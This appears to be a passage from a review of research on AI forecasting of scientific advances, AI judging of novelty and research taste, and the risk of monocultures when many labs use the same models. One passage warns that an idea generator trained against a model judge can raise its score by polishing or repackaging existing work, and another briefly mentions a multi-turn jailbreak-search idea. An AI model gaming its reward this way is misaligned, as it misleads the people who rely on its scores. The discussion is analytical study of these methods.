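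Twardy (2021), who ran SCORE's markets, reports in a post that prediction markets were 73% accurate on 103 pooled replications and that a simple p-value model did nearly as well "with different predictions". Combining the two should improve accuracy if they make different mistakes. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) found that sample size and effect size also predict replication.

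The contest compared its teams' predictions with a constant 50% and with random numbers. A language model that reads the whole paper should at least beat the p-value rule on the same claims. The Center for Open Science wants automated systems to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them to evaluate research. Neither the p-value rule nor the markets met that standard on those 70 studies.

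A study can also fail to replicate when its claim is true, so correctly predicting the failure does not show that the claim is false. In the economics example, the chance that the true effect is close to zero starts at 16%. A successful replication lowers it to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because replications of that size often miss real effects.

### Predicting new links between concepts

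Forecasting where a field will go next requires a way to describe a research direction. In the older approach, software builds a graph by extracting concepts from the titles and abstracts of papers and linking any two that appear in the same paper. A future direction is then a link that doesn't exist yet.

Suppose no paper has mentioned both "graph neural network" and "battery electrolyte", but each has appeared in papers with "molecular simulation" and "solubility". These shared neighbours make it more likely that a future paper will link the two. A program can calculate many such features for each unlinked pair, including how popular each concept is and how fast its popularity is growing. It learns from past years which features came before new links, then ranks today's unlinked pairs by how likely they are to be linked.

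Science4Cast, a 2021 competition, tested programs that predict new links between concepts, using a graph of about 64,000 concepts from artificial intelligence. The best entries used carefully chosen features of the graph rather than features learned by a neural network. Scoring is simple because a link either appears or doesn't. But a link doesn't show what anybody will do with the two concepts, and a program can do well by predicting links between popular concepts.

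### Forecasting advances after the cutoff

Language models can describe a research direction in sentences, which makes their forecasts more informative and harder to score. A May 2026 preprint by Wu, Lu and colleagues, *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turns 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into four kinds of question: whether an advance will happen by a given date, which of several approaches will achieve it, how one could achieve it, and when it will appear.

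The table shows results for advances after each model's cutoff. Guessing gives 50% on the first question and 25% on the second.

| Model | Will it happen? | Which approach? | Proposed method (0–10) | Predicted date, mean months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 79% | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 70% | 4.0 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48% | 59% | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 53% | 3.3 | 35.9 |
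| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 47% | 3.9 | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 43% | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The models have different cutoffs and therefore faced different sets of advances, so small differences between rows mean little.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models can reason about science but can't forecast it. The first column is weaker evidence for this than it seems. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50% on advances from before its cutoff, so the difficulty of predicting the future can't be the only problem. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible. One question was whether, by December 2025, a study would show that a certain kind of opioid-receptor drug strengthens the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening breathing and heart effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by then. That reasoning is sensible for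 any very specific claim, but the answer was yes because the question came from a real paper.

The date questions have a similar problem because they cover only advances that had appeared by March 2026. If a forecaster's dates were right on average for all the advances researchers were working towards, they would still look too late on this sample. Llama 3.3, one of the weakest models on the other questions, had the best score for dates.

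GPT-5.4 chose the right approach 79% of the time, but when it had to propose its own, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for matching the method that researchers actually used. Its proposals were much more detailed than GPT-4o's (6.2 compared with 2.9) but only slightly closer to the researchers' method (3.3 compared with 2.2). A proposal that differs from what the researchers did isn't necessarily bad, since several methods might have worked.

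The models made better forecasts when they could search only web pages from before the cutoff, so some of their errors without search came from not using knowledge that was already available.

### IdeaForecastBench

In the preprint *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) have models make their own predictions instead of answering prepared questions. Their benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, covers 52 topics in machine learning, such as medical imaging. At the start of each month from July 2024 to June 2025, a model receives earlier papers on a topic and proposes five research ideas, for a total of 624 episodes (52 topics × 12 months).

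Software then compares each idea with the papers that appeared over roughly the next four months and retrieves the ten most similar. A model judge gives each paper separate scores from 0 to 3 for addressing the same problem, using the same method and matching the idea's specific details. The idea counts as realised if the problem and method scores total at least 5 and the details score is at least 2.

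How a model receives the earlier papers greatly affects how often its ideas come true. When GPT-4.1 worked from up to 20 recent abstracts, at least one of its five ideas came true in 49% of episodes. When it first condensed up to 60 recent papers into a paragraph, the figure rose to 76%. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 57% to 95%.

A score of 95% is possible even if fewer than half of the ideas match a later paper. If each of five ideas had an independent 45% chance of a match, at least one would match 95% of the time. An average episode also has 313 later papers to match, and ideas that continue existing work count.

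Breadth may explain part of Qwen2.5's lead. A proposal as broad as "better retrieval for language models" will match a paper in almost any month, while a proposal for one particular algorithm probably won't. Li and colleagues had 832 forecasts assessed for breadth without reference to whether they came true, and Qwen2.5's were broader than GPT-4.1's. When matches had to agree more closely in detail, Qwen2.5 kept its lead under several of the ways of presenting the papers. But the stricter requirement doesn't remove the difference in breadth, so it's unclear how much of the lead comes from better anticipation.

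The result also depends on the judge, because small differences in interpretation decide whether an idea counts. One forecast proposed an automated search for ways around a chatbot's safety rules, using planned tactics over several turns. Two later papers got the same points for problem and method, but the judge accepted the first, which chose among seven predefined attacks, and rejected the second, which discovered its own strategies. Another reader might reasonably accept both. Li and colleagues therefore report the scores of two judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, separately. The two judges gave substantially different scores to a forecasting system that Li and colleagues trained.

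Leakage is possible here too, since limiting the papers a model receives doesn't remove what it learned in training. But leakage doesn't seem to explain the ranking, because Qwen3.5-9B scored lowest even though it is the newest of the four models and the most likely to have been trained on the later papers.

The 21 combinations of model and method did not include a baseline that resubmits five of the previous month's papers as its forecast. This baseline might score quite well because research topics change slowly, and a model would have to beat it to show that it can anticipate anything new.

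## Can models tell whether an idea is new and worth pursuing?

Models can't yet reliably tell whether an idea is new or worth pursuing. A small change in the instructions can alter a model judge's verdict on more than half of the ideas it compares, and model judges tend to favour model-written ideas that experts find unoriginal. Models predict fairly well which of two papers will attract more citations, but citations are a doubtful measure of importance. When agents propose research based on a field's literature, they often choose directions that researchers in the field later take, but seldom the same concrete approaches. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, and little of it covers the strongest models of late 2026.

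### Why novelty is hard to judge

A single earlier paper can show that an idea isn't new, but no search can prove that it is, because a paper with the same idea may use different terms or belong to another field.

When a search finds no earlier version of an idea, the chance that the idea is new depends on how often its source produces new ideas. Suppose a search finds an earlier version 80% of the time when one exists. If half of the ideas under review are new, an idea for which the search finds nothing has an 83% chance of being new. If only one in ten is new, the chance is 36%.

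Most ideas combine familiar parts, so a judge has to decide whether the combination was obvious. Two people who have read the same papers can reasonably disagree about that.

### The dispute over AI-generated ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared human and AI-generated research ideas in a study with more than 100 language technology researchers, and reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* that the study covered only seven topics and one idea-generating system. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had annotators check AI-generated research documents against earlier work and found that many closely matched existing papers.

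Both findings can be true, because a reviewer who hasn't read the earlier paper will mistake a copy of its idea for a new one. Novelty also doesn't guarantee a good result. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in follow-up work by Si and colleagues, the AI ideas lost some of their advantage once researchers carried them out. The models behind the 2024 ideas are long outdated, but results from newer models have not settled the dispute.

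### Where experts and model judges disagree

A full research idea is hard to assess because it includes a method that may or may not work. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, preprint, June 2026) therefore compares only research questions. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer-science papers. For a given paper, a model reads the earlier work that influenced it most, looks for gaps in that work and writes five questions. Judges then compare these with the paper's own question.

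For 50 papers, two experts and two model judges assessed how non-obvious the questions were. The experts didn't know which question came from GPT-5.5.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The model judges' preference is weaker than it looks, because the comparison used the best of GPT-5.5's five questions. If all six questions were equally good and there were no ties, the best of the five would beat the paper's question five times in six (83%). Gemini's 82% is therefore close to what a judge with no preference would produce. On the full benchmark, Gemini preferred the best of five questions from the much smaller Qwen3-30B to the paper's only 40% of the time, which suggests it rated a typical Qwen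 question below the papers' own.

The experts also differed from each other. Expert 1 clearly preferred the papers' questions, but Expert 2 preferred them by 28 to 19, which could be chance. They gave the same verdict on 60% of the pairs, compared with the 49% or so expected by chance given their separate totals. The experiment shows that at least one specialist has very different standards from the model judges, but two people are too few to show what specialists in general think.

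The experts' main complaint was that many of the generated questions were narrow, often just a small change to one of the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to measure this by comparing wording, but by that measure the papers' questions were closer to the background papers than the generated ones were. Asking Gemini to judge the questions directly worked better. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means that a question depends heavily on a single source, the papers' questions averaged 0.47. The models' averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.55, even when only the best of each five questions was counted.

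Gemini could therefore recognise narrow questions, but it didn't rate them lower when asked about novelty. Part of the difference may come from how the benchmark was built. A model reconstructed each paper's question with access to the finished paper's contributions, so the question may be broader than the one the researchers started with.

Another preprint, *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can write a useful assessment of novelty. It compares models' and reviewers' comments on 1,684 papers from a 2023 language-technology conference, and concludes that current models have a limited understanding of novelty. But the models receive only the passages where the authors claim that their work is new, and a reviewer given only those passages would also struggle to judge whether the claims were true.

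### How a change of wording alters the verdict

In an October preprint, Sternlicht and colleagues tested how much a judge's verdict depends on how the question is asked. They selected 154 highly rated ICLR 2026 conference papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They paired each with a less novel idea from the same research area. In one set, this was a rejected paper that reviewers had criticised as unoriginal. In the other, it was an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt, given only the name of the area.

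One version of the instructions told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was "judged as novel". A second version didn't mention the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. The table shows how often each judge chose the novel paper, counting ties as half right, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Human pairs, reviewers mentioned | Human pairs, not mentioned | Human and AI pairs, reviewers mentioned | Human and AI pairs, not mentioned |
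|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 76% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 80% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 78% | 95% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 82% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87% | 76% | 83% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 76% | 66% | 45% |

GPT-5.4 gave conflicting verdicts on 55.8% of the pairs that included an AI idea. At least one of any two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, whether or not the researchers labelled the ideas correctly.

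The questions in the two versions differ slightly. A judge told about the reviewers could look for the idea that resembles an accepted paper, without considering whether it is new. To remove differences in style, Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a method, but the instructions still had a large effect. The content of a plan may still reveal who wrote it, so this test doesn't fully rule out that explanation.

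The instability matters most when a developer uses a model judge to show that a new system has better ideas than an old one. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared Claude Opus 4.5's ideas with its own, it preferred the Opus ideas in 38% of pairs under the standard instructions and in 67% when the instructions mentioned reviewers. The developer could report an improvement or none depending on how the instructions were worded, which most readers would never notice.

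### Why searching the literature helped so little

Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five related abstracts for each idea. This improved only some of the judges, and never by more than 16 points, even though seeing earlier work should help if novelty is a claim about that work. To find out why, they examined ten cases where the abstracts had led GPT-5.4 to change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

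One AI-generated idea was a system that would learn to represent tastes and smells by relating them to images, language, sound and molecular structure. Without the five abstracts, GPT-5.4 dismissed the idea as "a broad composition of known components". The abstracts covered parts of the idea, such as predicting smell from molecular structure, but none covered all of it. After reading them, GPT-5.4 called the idea novel, even though papers it hadn't been shown might have covered the whole idea.

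GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake with an accepted paper that combined two mathematical methods for comparing probability distributions. Reviewers had praised the combination, and the model at first agreed. After reading one abstract about each method, it called the paper "a direct combination of existing ingredients", although neither abstract contained evidence that anyone had combined the two before.

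The instruction to assess novelty in relation to the supplied papers may have encouraged the first mistake. But GPT-5.6 Sol also did poorly as a judge when it had unlimited searches of earlier papers, with an average F1 score of 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 points higher with five abstracts, at about a tenth of the cost.

A computer science professor who judged 30 of the pairs without knowing the source preferred the human idea every time and found none of the AI ideas novel. The 30 included 25 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong. The professor's judgments support the researchers' labels, but they aren't a fair comparison of human and AI creativity. The human ideas came from some of the conference's best papers, while Sonnet 4.5 had no literature to work from and no chance to revise.

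### The dispute over an enzyme discovery

Even a perfect search of published papers would miss what other researchers know but haven't published. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. But a research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

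The two accounts don't fully contradict each other. Claude may have contributed to the work, and the system may have been new to the published literature, even if the Copenhagen group already knew about it. But if Claude received the group's findings before contributing, the central idea could have come from those findings. Deciding how much credit Claude deserves would require a dated record of what the group shared and what Claude added.

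### Training a judge on citations

Most new ideas aren't worth pursuing, so a researcher also needs taste. In the March 2026 preprint *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues try to teach a model taste, using citations as a record of what the scientific community values.

They first train a judge to predict which of two papers has more citations. From 2.1 million papers, they form 720,341 pairs in which both papers come from the same field and year but one has many more citations. The judge is given the titles, abstracts and dates, and reasons about the two papers before choosing one. It gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers for each pair and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

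They then use the judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other:

reward for an idea = comparisons it wins / number of other ideas

For example, if there are eight ideas, an idea that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71. Over many papers, the generator learns to produce the kind of idea the judge picks.

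Training Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, as the judge raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. It scored 83.1% on pairs of papers published in 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs. An answer counted only if the judge picked the correct paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. But the pairs excluded close calls, where a researcher would most want advice.

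The evidence for the generator is weaker because its ideas are still unpublished and have no citations to count. Tong and colleagues report that these ideas have higher "potential impact" than those of the untrained models, meaning that evaluators expect them to do better.

### Why citations are a doubtful measure of importance

In the preprint *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) object that citations reflect the researchers' visibility, the journal's prestige and professional networks more than the quality of the work. Citations also take years to accumulate. A paper can collect many because it provides a convenient dataset, or because others keep correcting it, while an important result in a small field gets few.

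Tong and colleagues defend citations by appealing to the philosopher David Hume, who thought the joint verdict of qualified judges could set a standard of taste. But a citation count includes citations from anyone who writes papers, whether or not they are good judges of the work, so it is closer to a measure of popularity.

Popularity is also the easiest thing for a judge to predict from a title and abstract. In one example, the trained judge correctly ranked a paper on an optimisation algorithm above one on generating training data. Its reasoning was that optimisation algorithms stay relevant while methods for producing data change quickly. That is a sensible forecast of demand for a topic, but it can be made without assessing whether the algorithm is good.

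Training a generator on such a judge can make the problem worse. In *TIGER*, a preprint about learning individual researchers' tastes, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that a generator can raise its predicted score without improving its ideas, for instance by polishing the description or repackaging existing work. To reduce this risk, they have another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before it is scored.

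### Do agents choose what researchers choose?

IdeaTaste, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, compares agents' proposals with what researchers decided to work on, whereas citations reflect what happened to a paper after publication. The benchmark, which was released in November 2026, gives agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, has them write proposals, and compares these with papers that researchers in the area published between January and August 2026. The study covers six models, four areas of computer science and more than 90,000 proposals.

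A model breaks each paper and proposal into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A human paper's part counts as covered if at least one similar proposal matches it. Rarer matches count for more:

weight of a part = −log₂(share of human papers whose part matches another similar human paper)

The type of contribution has a weight of 1 if half of the papers share theirs with a similar paper, and the research plan has a weight of 5 if only one in 32 does. An agent therefore can't get a high score just by naming popular problems.

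Human papers covered only 11% to 14% of one another's ideas on this measure. The agents covered about 2%, or 18% of the human level on average. They did somewhat better at citing the same literature, reaching 26% of the human level. They matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Neither a map of the field nor up to 17 times as many proposals closed the gap.

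Some of the gap comes from timing. A researcher who published in August 2026 could respond to papers and models that appeared in January, but the agents only had literature from up to the previous December. The human papers could therefore resemble one another in ways no agent could have anticipated.

A higher score doesn't always mean better taste either. In one set-up, Llama 4 Scout (released in April 2025) covered 6.0% of the human ideas about machine-learning systems, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) covered 2.3%. Llama's proposals may have been vaguer and so easier to match, as seems to have happened with some forecasts of what a field will study.

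An agent that departs from what everyone else is doing could have found something better. Zhong and colleagues tested this by asking experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and trailed them most in expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings, which suggests that most of them were weak ideas rather than good ones that researchers had missed. But the human ideas had an advantage, because researchers had already carried them out and had presumably abandoned many others that failed.

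### Choosing the next step of a project

Trehan and Chopra study a smaller decision. A model reads the goal and results of a recent machine-learning project and chooses between two next steps. The project's authors suggested one as future work, and the other comes from a similar paper. In one example, the project had trained an agent to answer questions from biomedical papers. Its authors wanted to give the agent tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations between papers. The alternative was to let experts approve or redirect the agent's decisions.

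Eight models each saw 80 such pairs in both orders. Depending on the model, they chose the authors' suggestion both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs and the alternative both times in 15% to 36%. In the rest, the choice changed with the order. A program that always picked the option closest in wording to the project description would have chosen the authors' suggestion in 80% of pairs, more than any of the models.

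This doesn't show that the models have worse taste than people. Ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, chose the authors' suggestion in 61% of their 95 answers. The published figures imply that the models would average between 59% and 67% if they too saw each pair once. The comparison is rough because the participants judged only 23 of the 80 pairs, but it gives no sign of a large gap.

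The authors' suggestion isn't necessarily the better one, because researchers often end a paper with ideas they don't intend to pursue, and some may keep their best ideas to themselves. The study is more informative about what models prefer. When models consistently disagreed with the authors, they often chose scaling up a method or applying it more widely over the authors' suggestion to improve it or put it to practical use.

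The models kept these preferences under most changes to the instructions. Even when Trehan and Chopra asked the models to predict what the authors would choose, most of their choices stayed the same.

### What scientists think of AI hypotheses

In the largest study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026, preprint revised in August), Bao, Wu and colleagues invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own research. The 6,749 participants provided 25,139 sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and willingness to pursue the hypothesis.

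Every model proposed null hypotheses far less often than people did. A null hypothesis here is a claim that an expected effect doesn't exist, such as that a gene suspected of causing a disease plays no part in it. Such a claim can save other laboratories years of work. Models may propose fewer of them because published papers mostly report effects, or because a request to explain a puzzle seems to call for a cause.

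The scientists preferred probable and familiar hypotheses to novel ones. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, regardless of its quality rating. The ideas that scientists would readily pursue may therefore be safe rather than important. The participants were volunteers, only about one for every 18 preprints, so they may have been unusually interested in AI.

Standard measures of novelty agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. Model judges gave most hypotheses moderately high scores and strongly favoured AI-written hypotheses when judging novelty. But a small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences predicted those preferences up to 27% better than leading models. It also agreed with the scientists more closely than they agreed with one another.

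Gu and colleagues found a similar benefit on a much smaller scale. Two doctoral researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 research ideas. Gu and colleagues then trained a separate copy of one model on each set of ratings and tested how often each copy ranked two new ideas in the same order as each researcher.

| Whose ratings the model learned from | Correct for researcher 1 | Correct for researcher 2 |
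|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 77% | 75% |
| Researcher 2 | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 46% |

The preprint's aim is to learn personal taste, but the two researchers had fairly similar tastes. A model trained on one researcher's ratings predicted the other's almost as well as a model trained on that person's own ratings. The researchers differed more from the language models than from each other, although the models also followed a more detailed scoring scheme. Models can therefore learn something about what researchers like, but they need to learn it from researchers instead of from other models. These results don't show whether the researchers' favourite ideas would succeed.

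### Is taste needed when results can be scored quickly?

When testing an idea takes little compute, an agent can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which the best methods from its automated researchers beat ideas from 28 human researchers. That result is significant, but it doesn't show that the agents can recognise a good idea before testing it, because they could also have succeeded by testing many poor ideas and discarding them.

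Taste matters more when ideas take longer to test. Suppose one idea in 100 works. If each test takes an hour, someone who picks ideas at random will need about 100 hours on average to find one that works, and someone whose picks succeed twice as often will save 50 hours. If each test takes a month, the random search takes more than eight years, and the better picker saves more than four. Running a clinical trial or building a new telescope takes far longer than a month, so scientists in many fields can't replace judgment with trial and error.

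Even in computing, fast scoring doesn't remove the need for judgment. In Fei and colleagues' study, one agent had to raise its average score on six problems. It knew exactly how it would be scored, but it spent its effort on a problem that barely affected the average.

Trehan and Chopra also point out that systems that improve code through repeated testing need a measurable goal before they start, and that much research begins without one.

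## What happens to science when many researchers rely on the same models?

If thousands of laboratories rely on the same model, they can all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The statistical reasoning is sound, but nobody has measured how often this happens. Papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers, though no study has shown that AI is the cause.

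### Four roles and three illusions

In their *Nature* perspective article *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They sort scientists' hopes for AI into four roles, and in each role AI can mislead the scientists who use it.

| Role | What AI would do | What scientists may wrongly believe |
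|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Summarise the literature and suggest hypotheses | The summary has no point of view |
| Surrogate | Supply simulated data, including simulated human participants | The simulated participants represent everybody |
| Quant | Analyse data too large or complex for people | A model that predicts well also explains |
| Arbiter | Review papers and predict which findings will replicate | The verdict is free of bias |

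The mistaken belief about the Quant is an *illusion of explanatory depth*. For example, a scientist may wrongly conclude that she understands a phenomenon because her model predicts it with 97% accuracy. An accurate model may work very differently from the process that produced the data, just as a barometer can predict a storm without explaining it.

An *illusion of exploratory breadth* can arise in any of the four roles, when scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that suit AI. Messeri and Crockett give a precedent from social science, where questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour after online studies became popular, because questionnaires are easier to run online. Researchers can publish more studies than ever without noticing that they have stopped asking some questions.

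The other three beliefs in the table are *illusions of objectivity*. In the preprint *L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur*, Tali Otmani (2026) describes simulated respondents that scored 85% at reproducing people's answers to the General Social Survey. Otmani objects that this assumes the people come from well-documented groups. An average of 85% could conceal a score of 90% for nine-tenths of the population and 40% for the rest. A researcher who used simulated participants to study that last tenth would be badly misled.

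Messeri and Crockett fear that these illusions will hide two *monocultures*. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but leaves it vulnerable to disease. In a monoculture of knowing, methods that suit AI crowd out the others. In a monoculture of knowers, a few tools replace people with different training and experience, who would have noticed different problems.

More accurate models wouldn't necessarily help, because people may trust a convincing tool more and check it less. Messeri and Crockett don't oppose AI in research, and they consider some uses low-risk, such as writing code that the scientist could have written.

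### Do scientists who use AI overrate their understanding?

There is little direct evidence. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better too, although they had no basis for this. Other studies found that people mistake what they can look up online for what they know, and that students overestimated their knowledge after answering test questions with AI help.

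These experiments tested members of the public and students, not working scientists. Expertise might protect scientists, at least within their specialty, and Messeri and Crockett list this as an open question. They also cite evidence that scientists have made overoptimistic claims based on machine-learning models, but that evidence concerns how well the models work, not how well the scientists understand their subject.

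To test directly whether AI creates an illusion of understanding, researchers could randomly assign scientists to analyse a dataset with or without it. The scientists would rate how well they understand the result, then explain it and predict what would happen under different conditions. If AI does create the illusion, self-ratings should exceed performance by more in the AI group than in the other group.

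### Narrower topics in 41 million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest test of the narrowing. It analyses 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI itself.

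The small language model BERT, trained on titles and abstracts, flagged 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the total. Its F1 score was 0.875 when measured against labels from human experts.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field and calculated, for each sample:

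knowledge extent = distance from the sample's centre to its farthest paper

After 1,000 repetitions, the median extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller. Their extent was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

Papers that cite the same study are also less likely to cite each other if that study used AI. Hao and colleagues found that the share of pairs in which one paper cites the other was 22% lower for these papers. They describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics, where researchers may duplicate work they don't know about. But the papers that cite a typical AI study cover a slightly wider range of topics than those that cite other studies, so individual AI papers don't seem to lead to narrower follow-up work.

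### Why the comparison doesn't show that AI narrows science

Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in topics with plenty of data, which AI needs. Scientists who already worked on such topics could adopt AI without changing subject. AI papers would then cover a narrower range of topics because of where AI is useful, even if no scientist had switched topics. To show that AI causes narrowing, researchers would need to follow similar scientists over time and check whether those who adopt AI move towards fewer topics. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

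The comparison group is also very broad. Papers that use electron microscopes probably cover a narrower range of topics than all the papers that don't, because any method suits some questions better than others. Comparing AI with other new methods would show whether 4.63% is unusual. And a narrow group of papers doesn't make science as a whole narrower unless it replaces broader work.

The individual gains have a similar problem. In their career analysis, Hao and colleagues count anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI user, so prolific scientists are more likely to qualify. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, 26% of scientists with 40 papers would qualify, compared with 4% of those with five. The gains remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but that may not remove all of the bias.

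The study also mostly covers older forms of AI, such as image-recognition networks. If a scientist got an idea from a chatbot and didn't mention it, the study would count them as a non-user. It therefore can't show much about reliance on language models.

Two other studies point the same way:

- Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, a preprint, used a different method to identify AI research among 227 million works. They also found it more concentrated in a few topics, but this too is only a correlation.
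- Bao and colleagues, who share an author with Hao's team, looked for null findings in the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of papers reporting no null finding had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The increase was larger in medicine, where AI use is more common. The timing fits, but other things changed around then too, such as the amount of research on the pandemic.

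### How shared errors defeat repeated checking

Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it and the editor will receive three favourable reports in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If the reviewers are three copies of one model that always fail together, this will happen in 20% of cases.

Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. In the middle column of the table, all reviewers miss the same 10% of the flaws, and each independently misses 11.1% of the rest, so each still misses 20% overall.

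| Number of reviewers | All miss the flaw, independent errors | All miss it, partly shared errors | All miss it, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% | 20% |

With partly shared errors, the second reviewer is a considerable help and the next eight add almost nothing.

The same problem affects measurements. Bao and colleagues describe each study's estimate as a sum:

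estimate = true effect + shared bias + the study's own error

Averaging many studies reduces their independent errors but not the bias they share. Even without a constant bias, correlated errors limit how much precision additional studies add. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 100 studies is only about as precise as the average of five independent ones.

In Bao and colleagues' simulation, AI speeds up research but makes errors more alike. Fields that already have many studies benefit least, because they gain little from extra studies and the shared errors remain. This result follows from the assumption that AI use increases shared error, so the simulation shows what could happen but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

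### A simulated research community

An AI tool can do harm even if no one accepts bad advice from it. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, August 2026) simulates a community of 100 researchers working on the same problem. Each researcher's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain animal model, and the value of each decision depends on several of the others. AI can advise on ten of these decisions, and each researcher has the expertise to explore only some of the 20 alone.

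In each round, a researcher does one of three things:

- copies the whole strategy of the most successful colleague in his or her network
- changes one decision within his or her own expertise
- asks the AI tool, which recommends the ten AI-related decisions of the most successful researcher in the community

Researchers adopt a change only if it improves their results, and they can always tell whether it does.

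Such a community can still get stuck. Suppose a strategy involves two decisions, A and B, and scores 0.6 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 1.0 with both. Someone who has chosen A is one step from the best strategy. But if the best strategy anyone has found so far is the one with neither, and the tool recommends it, that person will improve from 0.5 to 0.6 by accepting. Once everyone has accepted, changing either decision alone lowers the score, and nobody finds the strategy that scores 1.0.

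The shared tool gave the community an early advantage, but it often didn't last. The tool was most useful when the AI-related decisions were largely separate from the rest, researchers used it moderately, and each had limited expertise. When those decisions depended more on the others, the tool helped little at best and heavy use did harm, because advice that suited the leader's project often didn't suit other researchers' projects. They rejected bad advice, but still lost a round they could have used to explore.

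The tool reduced the variety of strategies by about 25% on average. This wasn't always harmful, since some communities converged quickly on a good strategy.

Fazelpour and colleagues also tried two other designs:

| Tool | What it recommends | Separate decisions | Entangled decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The leader's choices | Helps with light or moderate use | Little benefit or harmful |
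| Randomised | The choices of a random researcher in the top tenth | Helps even with heavy use | Little benefit or harmful |
| Personalised | The one change that would most improve the user's own strategy | Helps | Helps |

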